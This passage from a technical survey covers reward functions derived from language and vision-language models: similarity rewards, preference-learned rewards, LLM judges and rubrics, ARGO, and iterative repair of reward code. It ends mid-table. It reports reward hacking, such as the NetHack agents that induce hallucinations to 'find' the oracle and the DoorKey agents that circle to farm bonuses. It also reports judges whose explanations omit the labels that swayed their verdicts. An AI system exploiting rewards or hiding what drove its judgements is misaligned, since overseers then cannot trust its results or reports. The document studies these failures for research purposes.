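In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used this cosine as the whole reward. They trained a simulated humanoid on goals such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", using CLIP at each step to compare a picture of the humanoid with the text of the goal.

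They also tested a correction for parts of the picture that have nothing to do with the goal. It uses a second sentence that describes the ordinary situation, such as "a humanoid robot". The line through the embeddings of the two sentences roughly captures what kneeling adds. If every embedding has length 1 and s′ is the point on that line closest to s, the reward is

R = 1 − ½ ‖αs′ + (1 − α)s − g‖².

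This equals the plain cosine when α = 0 and depends only on the position along the line when α = 1. Intermediate values mostly worked better than either extreme, though the plain cosine was enough for the humanoid results below.

Rocamonde and colleagues tried to teach the humanoid eight poses. It learned five with 100% success: kneeling, sitting in a lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It managed hands on hips 64% of the time and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. One of them judged the videos and counted an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it. They suspect that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this humanoid because it has round feet.

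The simulation's appearance strongly affected how often the humanoid learned to kneel. The success rate was 36% with the simulator's original colours and camera. More realistic colours raised it to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. Model size had an even larger effect. Of four CLIP models, only the largest produced a humanoid that knelt, and the other three had a success rate of 0%. Yet the rewards' agreement with human labels improved smoothly with model size, so it could not predict which model would be good enough to train with.

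### Making the goals compete

A cosine has no natural cut-off for success. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, dealt with this by comparing the intended goal with other goals. They compute the cosine of the image with every goal on a list and turn the results into probabilities with a function called softmax:

p(goal) = exp(cos(s, goal) ÷ τ) ÷ the sum of exp(cos(s, g′) ÷ τ) over all goals g′ on the list.

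The temperature τ is a small positive number, and a smaller τ exaggerates the differences between cosines. The reward is 1 if the probability of the intended goal exceeds a threshold β, and 0 otherwise. Rocamonde and colleagues' reward has neither a softmax nor a threshold, although this formula is sometimes attributed to them.

Suppose an agent has to open Gmail on a simulated phone, and the list also contains the calculator and the clock. Let τ = 0.02 and β = 0.8. The cosines in this example are invented.

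| Screen | Cosine with Gmail | Cosine with calculator | Cosine with clock | Probability of Gmail | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home screen | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Gmail open | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 1 |

For the second row, dividing the cosines by 0.02 gives 14, 12 and 11, and e¹⁴ ÷ (e¹⁴ + e¹² + e¹¹) is 0.84. A plain cosine reward would have risen only from 0.25 to 0.28. The softmax makes the change clear, but it makes the reward depend on the rest of the list. If someone adds a calendar app whose cosine with the Gmail screen is 0.27, the probability of Gmail drops to 0.56 and the reward for the same screen falls to 0. Baumli and colleagues drew the competing goals at random from their tasks and kept them fixed throughout training so that the same image would always get the same reward.

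They tested the method on a simulated phone and in a simulated house, where the agent had to find, lift and move objects. Here too, increasing the model's size from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) made the rewards more accurate on recorded episodes and the trained agents more successful.

The wording of the goal also mattered considerably. On the phone, agents trained with the goal "Screenshot of [app] on Android" did better than those trained with "Open [app]". Baumli and colleagues think this is because CLIP learned from captions, which usually describe pictures and seldom give commands. The person writing the goal therefore has to describe what success looks like, even if a command would be more natural.

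Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget. The true success rate rose with the CLIP reward, though it stayed somewhat lower. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because agents trained for longer might have found exploits. Each episode also ended as soon as CLIP gave a reward of 1, so an agent could not collect the reward repeatedly.

Similarity rewards are still common baselines. *MVR* (2026) describes a newer reward based on videos and compares it with Rocamonde and colleagues' method and RoboCLIP. RoboCLIP measures how well a video of a whole attempt matches the goal sentence and gives a single reward at the end.

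### Learning a reward from comparisons

Asking a model which of two situations is better avoids the need for a scale. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to NetHack, a difficult computer game in which the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. The game shows a short text message on 10% to 20% of its screens, for example when a door opens or the player bumps into a wall. A text-only model can judge events from these messages.

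Klissarov and colleagues collected messages from earlier agents of varying skill. They showed pairs of messages to Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, and asked it to summarise what it knew about NetHack, analyse both messages and choose the better one or neither. In one sentence of the prompt, they also told the model to prefer agents that raise their score, for instance by killing monsters or going down the stairs.

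They then trained a small network to give each message a number r that fits these choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula from statistics. It sets the probability that message A beats message B to

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

Training minimizes the average loss, −ln P(the chosen message wins). If the network gives 1.5 to an opening door and 0.5 to a bump into a wall, the formula gives the door a 73% chance of winning. The loss is then 0.31 if Llama 2 chose the door and 1.31 if it chose the wall. In the second case, training pushes the two numbers closer together or reverses their order. When Llama 2 chose neither, the loss is smallest if the two numbers are equal.

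This formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to every reward would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine where zero is. This can matter in reinforcement learning because a positive reward at every step gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode. Klissarov and colleagues set all rewards below a threshold to zero. They also reduced the reward for a message each time it recurred in the same episode, which discourages the agent from repeating one rewarding event.

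Agents trained only on this reward reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. They killed more monsters and survived longer, while the score-trained agents rushed down into levels that were too dangerous for them. Adding one sentence to the prompt could also change how an agent played. Compared with an agent whose prompt gave no guidance, one whose prompt favoured gold collected 106% more gold, and one whose prompt favoured combat killed 150% more monsters.

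The wording of the prompt also had an unplanned effect. One task rewards the agent for finding a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on this reward together with the one from Llama 2 succeeded about 30% of the time, but they almost never left the first level. They had learned to kill and eat a mould that made them hallucinate, then wait until a nearby monster looked like the oracle, which the environment counted as success. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the prompt without really changing its meaning, the agents went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. Nobody could have told beforehand, from reading the two prompts, which one would lead to the hallucination.

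### Comparing images, and why comparisons beat scores

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, extended the approach to images, so that it no longer needs messages or descriptions. Their system alternates between training the agent and improving its reward:

1. The agent practises with the current reward, and the software stores images of what happens.
2. The software picks random pairs of images and asks a vision-language model to describe each image and say whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal.
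3. In a second request, the model reads its own analysis and answers 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, or −1 if it can't tell. The software discards the pairs marked −1.
4. The remaining answers train an image network with the same Bradley-Terry loss, and the software uses the new network to recompute the rewards of all stored experience.

The prompt is the same for every task except for a short phrase such as "to open the drawer". The researchers tested the separate analysis step on four tasks, and it helped on three.

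They compared this with asking the same model for a score between 0 and 1. The test was quite fair, because they also used the scores to train an image network of the same design, and both methods made the same number of requests (though each comparison request included two images). Comparisons produced better agents than scores on all seven tasks, which ranged from balancing a pole to folding a cloth. On six of the seven tasks, the model's comparisons worked at least as well as perfect comparisons computed from the simulator's own reward. Plain CLIP similarity solved only the pole task.

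The drawer task is an example of how scores can fail. Early in training the drawer is nearly always shut or almost shut, and the model probably gave most of those images a score of 0. A network trained to predict the scores can then do well by predicting 0 for every image, which is what happened. When asked to compare two images, the model can still distinguish a drawer open by two centimetres from one open by one. It made many mistakes in these comparisons, especially between similar images, but it was right more often than wrong on every task, and the network could learn from the overall pattern.

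*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), however, argues that ratings make more effective and efficient use of the model than pairwise comparisons do. It describes a later system that learns the reward from the model's ratings of each observation. The problem with the drawer may therefore lie less in absolute judgements themselves than in how a system obtains and learns from them.

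Like reward code, Motif's finished network computes rewards without further calls to a language model, but nobody can read it. Wang, Sun and colleagues' reward for opening a drawer is a set of learned numbers in a stack of image filters, with no line that specifies the reward for each centimetre the drawer opens. With Motif, a person can at least sort the game's messages by reward and see which ones rank highest. The reward network for the agent trained to collect gold, for example, ranked messages about finding gold pieces near the top, along with the question "In what direction?". Camera images don't form a short list that a person could sort and read this way.

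### Models trained to give rewards

The systems described so far use general-purpose models as they are. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, instead trained a vision-language model specifically to reward robots. They started from Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and produced three separate versions of it:

- The progress version looks at the current image and outputs one of eleven values from 0.0 to 1.0.
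- The completion version outputs 1 if the task is finished and 0 if it isn't.
- The comparison version looks at the current image and an earlier one and outputs +1 if the current one is closer to the goal, or −1 if the earlier one is.

The training data came from 24 collections of recordings of robots and people handling objects. Wu and colleagues took eleven evenly spaced images from each recording and labelled each with its position in time, so an image from halfway through gets 0.5. This avoids labelling by hand, but time only approximates progress. If a robot fumbles for most of a recording and then grasps the object at the last moment, the labels still rise evenly.

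The resulting estimates are rough. The progress version was off by 0.30 on average on recordings outside its training data, compared with 0.38 for the original Qwen3-VL. Special training hardly changed the completion judgements, which were right 69% of the time before and after.

Wu and colleagues then tested the rewards on simulated robot tasks that they had kept out of the training data. They started with a policy that had already learned from demonstrations and used reinforcement learning with each reward to try to improve it.

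| Reward | Average success | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 55.6% | 3.3 |
| Comparison | 56.6% | 1.2 |
| Completion | 57.0% | 2.2 |
| Progress | 58.9% | 2.2 |
| All three added together | 55.3% | 1.9 |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% | 1.9 |

The progress reward produced about two thirds as much improvement as the simulator's own reward, without access to the simulator's internal data. But the gain of 3.3 points is no larger than the spread of the starting policy's results. Wu and colleagues also trained only one policy with each reward and evaluated it five times, so the standard deviations don't include variation between training runs. The order of the rewards in the table could easily change with more runs.

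Training with progress or comparison rewards from the original Qwen3-VL gave success rates of 54.4% and 53.3%, both lower than with no further training. Training with its completion reward gave 57.6%, slightly higher than with the specially trained version's completion reward.

Progress rewards did better than comparison rewards, but this doesn't contradict the earlier results from Wang, Sun and colleagues, who used comparisons to train a network that gives finely graded rewards. Wu and colleagues used each comparison answer directly as the reward, so the robot receives +1 whether it has moved a little closer to the goal or a lot. A slow approach can then accumulate more total reward than a quick one. The progress reward has a different weakness. It equals the estimated progress rather than the change in that estimate, so a robot that waits at 0.9 keeps receiving 0.9. Neither reward has the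 potential-based form that would rule out such effects.

Speed is another reason to prefer the progress version. It needs about 0.4 seconds per answer, while the comparison version needs about 7 because it writes a short explanation first. To save time, the system requests a new reward only every tenth step and reuses the last one in between. Training took about 768,000 steps, which required about 77,000 requests. If the system made them one after another, they would take about eight hours with the progress version and more than six days with the comparison version.

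The clearest gains came from real robots, although not through reinforcement learning. For each of four tasks, Wu and colleagues recorded 60 attempts, scored them with the progress version and retrained the policy to imitate the better ones. Success rose on every task, from 28 to 37 out of 60 for opening a drawer and from 5 to 53 for pulling a tissue out of a box. When the scores came from the original Qwen3-VL instead, success on the tissue task rose to 57, but success on the drawer task fell from 28 to 11. Evidently, retraining on a general-purpose model's scores can improve performance on one task and harm it on another, and the scores alone are not enough to predict which will happen.

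During training, the progress version learned to write out its reasoning about the scene before giving a value. When it supplies rewards, it leaves out the reasoning and returns only the number.

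## What each form shows of the reasoning behind a reward

Cao and colleagues claim that code reflects a model's reasoning. This claim combines three ideas: that a reader can use the code to work out the reward for any situation, to see why the model chose its terms and weights, and to foresee what an agent will do with them. Only the first holds up well.

### The number and the reason for it

Anyone can calculate the reward by hand from the reward program, the values it reads from the environment, and anything it has stored about the episode. *Large-Scale AI in Telecom* (2025) makes no stronger claim for reward code.

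The reader needs to know what the values mean. In MiniGrid, actions 0 and 1 turn the agent and action 2 moves it forward. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Haiku sometimes got these numbers wrong, apparently taking them for directions on the map. A line that gives 0.05 for action 0 might look like a bonus for heading the right way, but it rewards turning on the spot. After the researchers described every action and data field in the prompt, automatic checks found no invalid actions or invented fields.

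It is much harder to learn from the code why the model chose a particular number. The weights of 0.3 and 0.5 in Text2Reward's cube program imply that moving the gripper 10 centimetres closer to the cube is worth as much as moving the cube 6 centimetres closer to the goal, but GPT-4 may have had no particular reason for that ratio.

Names and comments can help readers understand reward code, but they may not match what the code does. For example, anyone who trusted the name `penalty` in Eureka's program for the robot hand would misunderstand what the line does at high speeds.

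When a system searches through many reward programs, the reasons for a weight become even harder to find. The system may keep a weight only because one training run got lucky, and if a numerical optimiser sets the weights, they don't come from the language model's reasoning. A person could ask the model to justify a weight afterwards, but the answer would be new text that might not describe how the model arrived at it.

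### Three rewards for a corridor

Foreseeing behaviour is difficult because training responds to the total reward over a whole episode, and that total can be hard to guess from the individual terms. Suppose an agent walks along a corridor of squares numbered 0 to 10. It starts on square 0, tries to move one square left or right at each step, and finishes when it reaches square 10. There is no time limit, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Here are three possible rewards, which depend on the agent's old and new positions:

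```python
def goal_only(old, new):
    return 1.0 if new == 10 else 0.0

def progress(old, new):
    if new == 10:
        return 1.0 - 0.1 * old
    return 0.099 * new - 0.1 * old

def progress_edited(old, new):
    if new == 10:
        return 1.0 - 0.09 * old
    return 0.099 * new - 0.09 * old
```

`goal_only` and `progress` rank all policies in the same order, because `progress` is `goal_only` with potential-based shaping. The potential is 0.1 × position, and it drops to 0 at the goal. Switching programs doesn't change the return of any route from square 0, and the direct route earns 0.91 under both. The programs still look very different. `progress` gives about 0.1 for every step forward and takes away about 0.1 for every step back. The final step onto the goal also earns only 0.1, so a reader might wrongly conclude that reaching the goal hardly matters.

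`progress_edited` looks almost identical to `progress`, with 0.09 in place of 0.1. The change adds 0.01 × the old position to the reward at every step, so the agent gets more reward the longer it stays near the goal. Walking straight to the goal has a return of about 1.3. Walking to square 9 and then pacing between squares 8 and 9 forever has a return of about 8.1, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

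Someone who knows about shaping could catch this by checking that 0.099 is exactly 0.99 times the other coefficient. Checking by eye is impractical when there are a dozen terms that depend on different variables.

Software can sometimes remove the shaping from a reward. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, searched for the potential that makes a reward as simple as possible, for example by bringing most of its values close to zero. They tested this on a ten-by-ten grid where only one square had a reward. They obscured that reward with several kinds of shaping, including random values, and the search recovered something close to the original.

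The method only needs to query the reward, so it works on neural networks as well as on code. But networks trained on comparisons still looked noisy afterwards, probably because they contained real errors. Jenner and Gleave also warn that training with two equivalent rewards can produce different policies. An agent in the corridor would probably learn much faster from `progress` than from `goal_only`.

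Reward code for DoorKey has produced unintended behaviour. One program that Wang and colleagues tested gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. A reader of the code could have spotted this risk with simple arithmetic, because with γ = 0.99 an endless run of these bonuses is worth 2, while the goal is worth at most 1.

The Haiku program with bonuses of 0.2 for the key and 0.25 for the door also gave the agent 0.01 per step for holding the key. Collected forever, this bonus is worth about 1, roughly as much as the goal. Whether it distracts the agent depends on the discount factor, which is not in the program, and on what the agent happens to discover early in training. In a trial of 500 episodes, the agent succeeded 29% of the time.

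Programs that Haiku wrote from the same prompt gave very uneven results. Average success on the larger DoorKey grid was 58%, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, so most agents either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. Wang and colleagues also trained agents with every combination of five programs and five random seeds. The choice of program accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success, with an uncertainty range of 66% to 100%.

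In principle, a good enough reader could have predicted most of these DoorKey results from the code. In continuous control tasks, such as making a simulated robot run, chance during training seemed to matter more, so even a reader who understood the code perfectly would be uncertain about much of the outcome.

### Explanations that judges write

If a judge rates a DoorKey state at 7, the rating alone doesn't show how or why the judge chose that number. A person can ask the judge to explain, and a few sentences of plain language can be more informative about reasons than a line of code, but the explanation may not describe what produced the score.

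One way to test this is to change something irrelevant and see whether the judge mentions it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts, and to explain each choice. A label after each text gave an invented fact about it, such as a date of 1950 or 2025. The researchers then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

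With factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the 2025 label, but it never mentioned the date in its explanations. With creative texts, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and it never mentioned the date either. Gemma 3 mentioned the dates of factual answers in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 in 57%, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. With creative texts, they mentioned the dates in 0% and 5% of explanations. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study that used the same two measures, found no mentions.

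A recent date can be a sensible reason to prefer a factual answer, so the shift is not always a fault. But a person reading the explanations would not know that the date had any influence, which is a problem for oversight. These models were fairly old by late 2026, and explanations from newer ones may reveal such influences more often.

The order in which a judge works also seems to matter. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open models to compare two paraphrases of the same summary, each labelled with the kind of system that had supposedly written it. The labels were false at first, and the researchers then revealed the true ones. With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. Asking them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency hardly helped.

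Making the judges write notes on each criterion, with quotations, before giving any scores did help. They could not change these notes later and had to base their scores on them. These judges changed their verdicts in only 5% to 22% of cases. Part of the improvement probably came from their more often calling the two summaries equal, which is the right answer for paraphrases. The study covers only summaries and gives no confidence intervals.

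Tapwal and colleagues also report that labels led judges to rewrite their explanations heavily even when the verdict stayed the same. They put the change at 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. That seems implausibly large, because it would mean that the embeddings of two explanations of the same verdict pointed in largely opposite directions.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for poor reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split human experts' explanations of their preferences into separate reasons and counted how many of these a judge included among its own top five reasons. The best models included only about 40%.

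In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, chose the same response as the expert. o3 cited the other response's excess length and its omission of the product's name. o3-mini cited the emoji and a heading containing "Under 100 Characters" as strengths, but it did not check the length and gave none of the expert's four reasons. The two models had similar accuracy overall, so their verdicts alone would not have revealed the difference in their reasoning.

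Wang, Liu and colleagues found that training a judge only to reach the right verdict made its reasons less like people's. Rewarding it for its reasons as well raised the share of human reasons it recovered from 25% to 37%.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. Models gave correct preferences with flawed critiques at a rate of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a much smaller model trained as a judge. In mathematics, the same models very rarely reached a correct answer through flawed reasoning. This difference makes sense, because a guess between two responses is right half the time, while a faulty derivation seldom ends in the correct answer.

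Both studies measure whether a judge's reasons agree with people's reasons, not whether the judge's reasons caused its verdict. A judge could repeat an expert's reasons without using them, or rely on a good reason that no expert wrote down.

### Rubrics and the weighing of criteria

A rubric is more stable than an explanation, because people can settle the criteria before the judge evaluates any behaviour. They can object to a criterion or notice that one is missing, but they cannot see how the judge combines the criteria into a single verdict.

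*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much of a language-model judge's reasoning remains hidden. The judges compared chatbot responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. If a judge always weighed the five scores in the same way, a formula fitted to those scores should predict its verdicts almost perfectly.

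The formula left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it left about 90% unexplained without written reasoning and 71% with it. The judges also barely distinguished between the criteria, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs.

Some of the unexplained variation may be sensible, because the prompt told the judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the type of question. If so, the weights change from question to question, and a person who has only the rubric does not know them.

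The numbering of the scale can affect a score. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, but left the criteria unchanged. They converted the reversed scores back and checked how often the results matched the normal scores. For comparison, they also asked each judge to score everything twice on the normal scale.

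When Gemma 4 scored summaries twice on the normal scale, it gave the same score 98% of the time. With the scale reversed, agreement fell to 81%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the scale reduced agreement by more than two percentage points in 30 of 35 combinations. The written criteria therefore do not fully determine the score, even for a very consistent judge.

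### ARGO: describing a reward network with a rubric

A rubric can also describe a reward that has no readable form. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, present a method from OpenAI called ARGO, short for Automated Rubric Grader Optimization. It starts from a reward model of the kind that developers use to tune chatbots, a network that has learned from many human choices between two responses. ARGO then searches for a rubric that makes a language model judge agree with this network. The search minimises

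E[KL(rm(y₁ > y₂ | x), llm(y₁ > y₂ | x, rubric))].

Here x is a user's prompt and y₁ and y₂ are two responses to it. The term rm is the probability that y₁ is better according to the reward model, llm is the same probability according to the judge with its rubric, and E is the average over all examples. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the reward model's probability is p and the judge's is q, it equals

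p ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)].

Suppose the reward model gives y₁ an 80% chance of being better. The divergence is 0 if the judge also gives 80%, 0.09 if it gives 60%, and 0.53 if it gives 30%. The divergence is therefore much larger when the judge reverses the preference than when it is only a little less sure of it.

ARGO repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes candidate rubrics, usually with a list of criteria, a description of each and a scoring scheme.
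2. A fixed judge uses each rubric to compare pairs of responses, and software measures how closely its preferences match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the rubric-writing model more likely to produce rubrics that scored well.
4. The system reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the rubric writer's prompt to reflect what worked and what did not.

Sodhi and colleagues applied this to two reward models, one that had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and one that had learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. For the ordinary users, rubrics trained on the reward model's preferences reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained directly on the users' choices.

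The researchers think the reward model is easier to describe because it smooths out noise in people's choices. Part of the gap may simply come from how accuracy was measured. Elsewhere in the post, accuracy means agreement with the reward model, and if it means the same here, the rubrics trained on that model's preferences had an advantage.

The rubrics revealed several biases. The reward model for ordinary users favoured responses that accepted the user's premise, sounded confident and gave something concrete, "even if minor inaccuracies" came with it. It seemed to penalise caution. Training a chatbot on these preferences could encourage flattery and confident errors. The experts' reward model favoured direct answers and short refusals, and penalised made-up details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email. The two groups also saw different prompts and responses,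 so these differences don't reflect taste alone.

In a separate test, ARGO described a reward model for the appearance of web pages. The rubrics gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model preferred a page with broken buttons because it looked better.

The rubrics for the experts' reward model also changed in form during training. In the first 200 steps, many contained strict rules, or gates, such as a cap of 3 on the overall score of any response with an invented citation. Rubrics from the next 400 steps often had explicit weights, for example 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. After that, most gates and weights disappeared, and the rubrics left it to the judge to combine the criteria. Agreement with the reward model improved during training.

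The rubrics that matched the reward model best included the least explanation of how to weigh the criteria, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to read the whole rule. At 76% agreement, the judge would still differ from the reward model on about one pair in four, so even a good rubric omits or misstates some of what the network has learned.

### Rebuilding a reward from readable features

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tried to imitate a reward network with a formula whose weighing anyone can calculate. For an open-ended request, such as how to make a good first impression, their reward is

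(words ÷ 100) × (unique trigrams ÷ all trigrams) × relevance.

Repeating trigrams, which are runs of three words, lowers the reward. Relevance is the similarity between the embeddings of the request and the response. If a question has a fixed answer, such as the number of films in a series, the formula ignores length and uses similarity to a reference answer instead of relevance to the request.

Kim and Seo trained chatbots on this formula. Every 500 steps, they checked whether StarlingRM-34B, a large reward network, also gave the responses higher scores. When they rewarded length alone, the network's scores rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell. With the full formula, the two rewards rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.99 on one dataset and 0.97 on another.

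Individual judgements were much harder to reproduce. On a benchmark of response pairs, the formula chose the better response 59.5% of the time, compared with 85.1% for StarlingRM-34B. A few simple features were enough to imitate the network's general effect on a chatbot, at least for everyday helpfulness, but they missed many of the differences between responses that the network can detect.

The formula is also less readable than it looks, because a neural network produces the relevance score and GPT-4 decides which requests are open-ended. The researchers checked 100 of GPT-4's decisions and agreed with about 83% of them.

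These percentages measure agreement with a benchmark's labels, while ARGO's measure agreement with the reward network, so the two are not comparable. Kim and Seo could write down the weighing exactly but lost much of the detail. The rubrics of Sodhi and colleagues matched the labels better when the weighing was left to the judge instead of written down.

The table below answers the three sorting questions for each main form of reward and also lists what a person can learn about the reasons behind it.

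| Form | Does training call the model? | Can a person read the rule? | Can a person change one part alone? | What can a person learn about the reasons? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Template with numbers from a model | No | Yes | Yes, within the terms that people have provided | The model's description of the intended motion, but not why it chose each number |
| Code that a model writes freely | No | Yes, though its effect on behaviour may be hard to foresee | Yes | Only what names and comments suggest, and these may not match the code |
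| Judge with a rubric | Yes | The criteria, but not how the judge weighs them | The wording of a criterion, though other scores may shift | The judge's explanation, which may leave out what mattered |
| Judge that gives only a score | Yes | Only the prompt | No | Nothing |
| Preference-trained network | Only to compare behaviour beforehand | No | No, this takes new comparisons or new training | An approximate description, from a method such as ARGO |

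## Where reward code fails

A reward program can run without errors and still train a useless agent. Sometimes one of its terms is wrong, which rewriting the code can fix. Sometimes every term works, but the program rewards a goal that differs from the designer's. Rewriting can fix this only if something reveals the mistake. Other qualities never enter the program because no variable in the environment measures them, and rewriting the code can't make up for a missing variable.

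### Faulty terms

Wang and colleagues found two recurring faults in the reward programs that Claude Haiku wrote for their grid worlds. One is reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step add up until they outweigh the reward for finishing the task. The other is misreading the interface, as when Haiku mixed up the action numbers. They also found a rarer fault, weak shaping, in which the bonuses are too small to guide the agent. This is hard to confirm, because an agent that got too little guidance looks much like one that trained badly for other reasons.

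A full description of the interface got rid of the misreadings, but some formal errors remained. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another model in the study, produced 29 revisions that the software rejected, mostly because it could not find the function in the answer or because the code imported forbidden libraries. These errors require a retry, but the rejected code never reaches training. *Text2Touch* (2025), which had a language model write rewards for a robot hand with touch sensors, also found that a better-structured prompt greatly reduced code failures in its environment of more than 70 variables.

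Flooding is harder to catch because the code is valid and each reward looks harmless on its own. Whether it does damage depends on how the rewards add up over a whole episode.

### Why walking in circles paid

The DoorKey program that gave 0.02 for every forward step made endless walking worth up to 0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 2, twice the most that the goal can pay. But an agent can't walk in circles without turning, so suppose that three quarters of its actions are forward steps. A lap around a block of two by six squares has this share, with 12 steps forward and 4 turns. Endless walking is then worth about 1.5. (The limit of 640 steps hardly matters, because discounting has made the later bonuses almost worthless by then.)

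Suppose an agent reaches the goal in 30 steps, 20 of them forward. The environment gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × 30 ÷ 640 = 0.958 on the last step, which discounting reduces to 0.716. The forward bonuses add about 0.35 if they are evenly spread, for a total of 1.06. Walking in circles earns a higher total, so the reward favors an agent that never touches the key over one that reaches the goal.

Small changes reverse this result:

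| Bonus per forward step | Discount factor | Endless walking | Solution in 30 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.50 | 1.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

The reward program contains only one of the numbers this table depends on, the bonus. The discount factor is in the training settings, the step limit is in the environment, and nobody knows how long a solution takes until an agent has found one.

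An agent may not find the solution even when it is worth more than the bonuses. Early in training, the agent collects walking bonuses from its first step but reaches the goal only by luck, so it learns almost entirely from the bonuses. This may be why Haiku's bonus of 0.01 per step for holding the key did so much harm, although the goal was worth about as much.

### Repairing a program with training results

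Wang and colleagues treat a bad reward program as a bug to fix. Their method, which they call diagnostic-driven refinement, works as follows:

1. Haiku writes a program, and an agent trains on it for 500 episodes.
2. If the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, the program is good enough. If not, software compares its average reward per episode with its success rate. A reward above 0.5 with success below 20% triggers a warning about reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, the warning is that the shaping is too weak.
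3. Haiku receives the old program, the results, any warnings and a fixed list of common faults. It then writes a new version.
4. After at most three revisions, a new agent trains for 3,000 episodes on the final program.

The circling agent would trigger the first warning because, under the assumptions above, it collects a reward of about 9.6 per episode before discounting and almost never succeeds.

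The paper shows each step in the repair of one program, the DoorKey program with bonuses of 0.2 for the key and 0.25 for the door. The first version succeeded 29% of the time. Haiku then removed the reward for holding the key and added a bonus for getting further to the right than before, which raised success to 67%. Next it increased the key and door bonuses to 0.5 and added more rewards for exploring, which raised success to 78%. The last version dropped the exploration rewards and penalised the agent for staying still for 60 steps. It reached 99%, but after 3,000 episodes of training rather than the 500 used for the earlier versions, so some of the final gain may come from longer training.

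None of the warnings would have triggered in this example under the published thresholds, because success was never below 20%. Haiku received only the numbers and the fixed list, which includes an instruction not to add bonuses at every step.

Across tasks, the results were mixed. The table gives average success rates over ten training runs:

| Task | No shaping | First program | After refinement | Reward written by people |
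| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoorKey, eight by eight | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor (find a key off a corridor) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup (unlock a door, pick up a box) | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap (cross a strip of lava) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms (find the goal in four rooms) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the last two tasks, the agents did better on average without Haiku's rewards. Refinement recovered only some of the loss.

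### Which part of the repair helps

The refined programs also benefited from the list of common faults, so the large gains on DoorKey and KeyCorridor do not show that the warnings work. Wang and colleagues ran several controls to separate the effects of the warnings and the list.

In one control, Haiku received only the success rate and the average reward, with a request to write something better. Success on KeyCorridor was 11.5%, compared with 86.7% for the full method, so trying again was not enough on its own. In a second control, Haiku also received the list of faults but no warnings, and success was 70.7%. The 16-point gap between this control and the full method could be due to chance, because each condition had only ten runs and results varied widely.

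The strictest comparison gave Haiku the list and a complete description of the interface before it wrote its first program. The researchers then trained agents both on that first program and on a refined version. They did this with three models on two tasks:

| Model | DoorKey, first program | DoorKey, refined | KeyCorridor, first program | KeyCorridor, refined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
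| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
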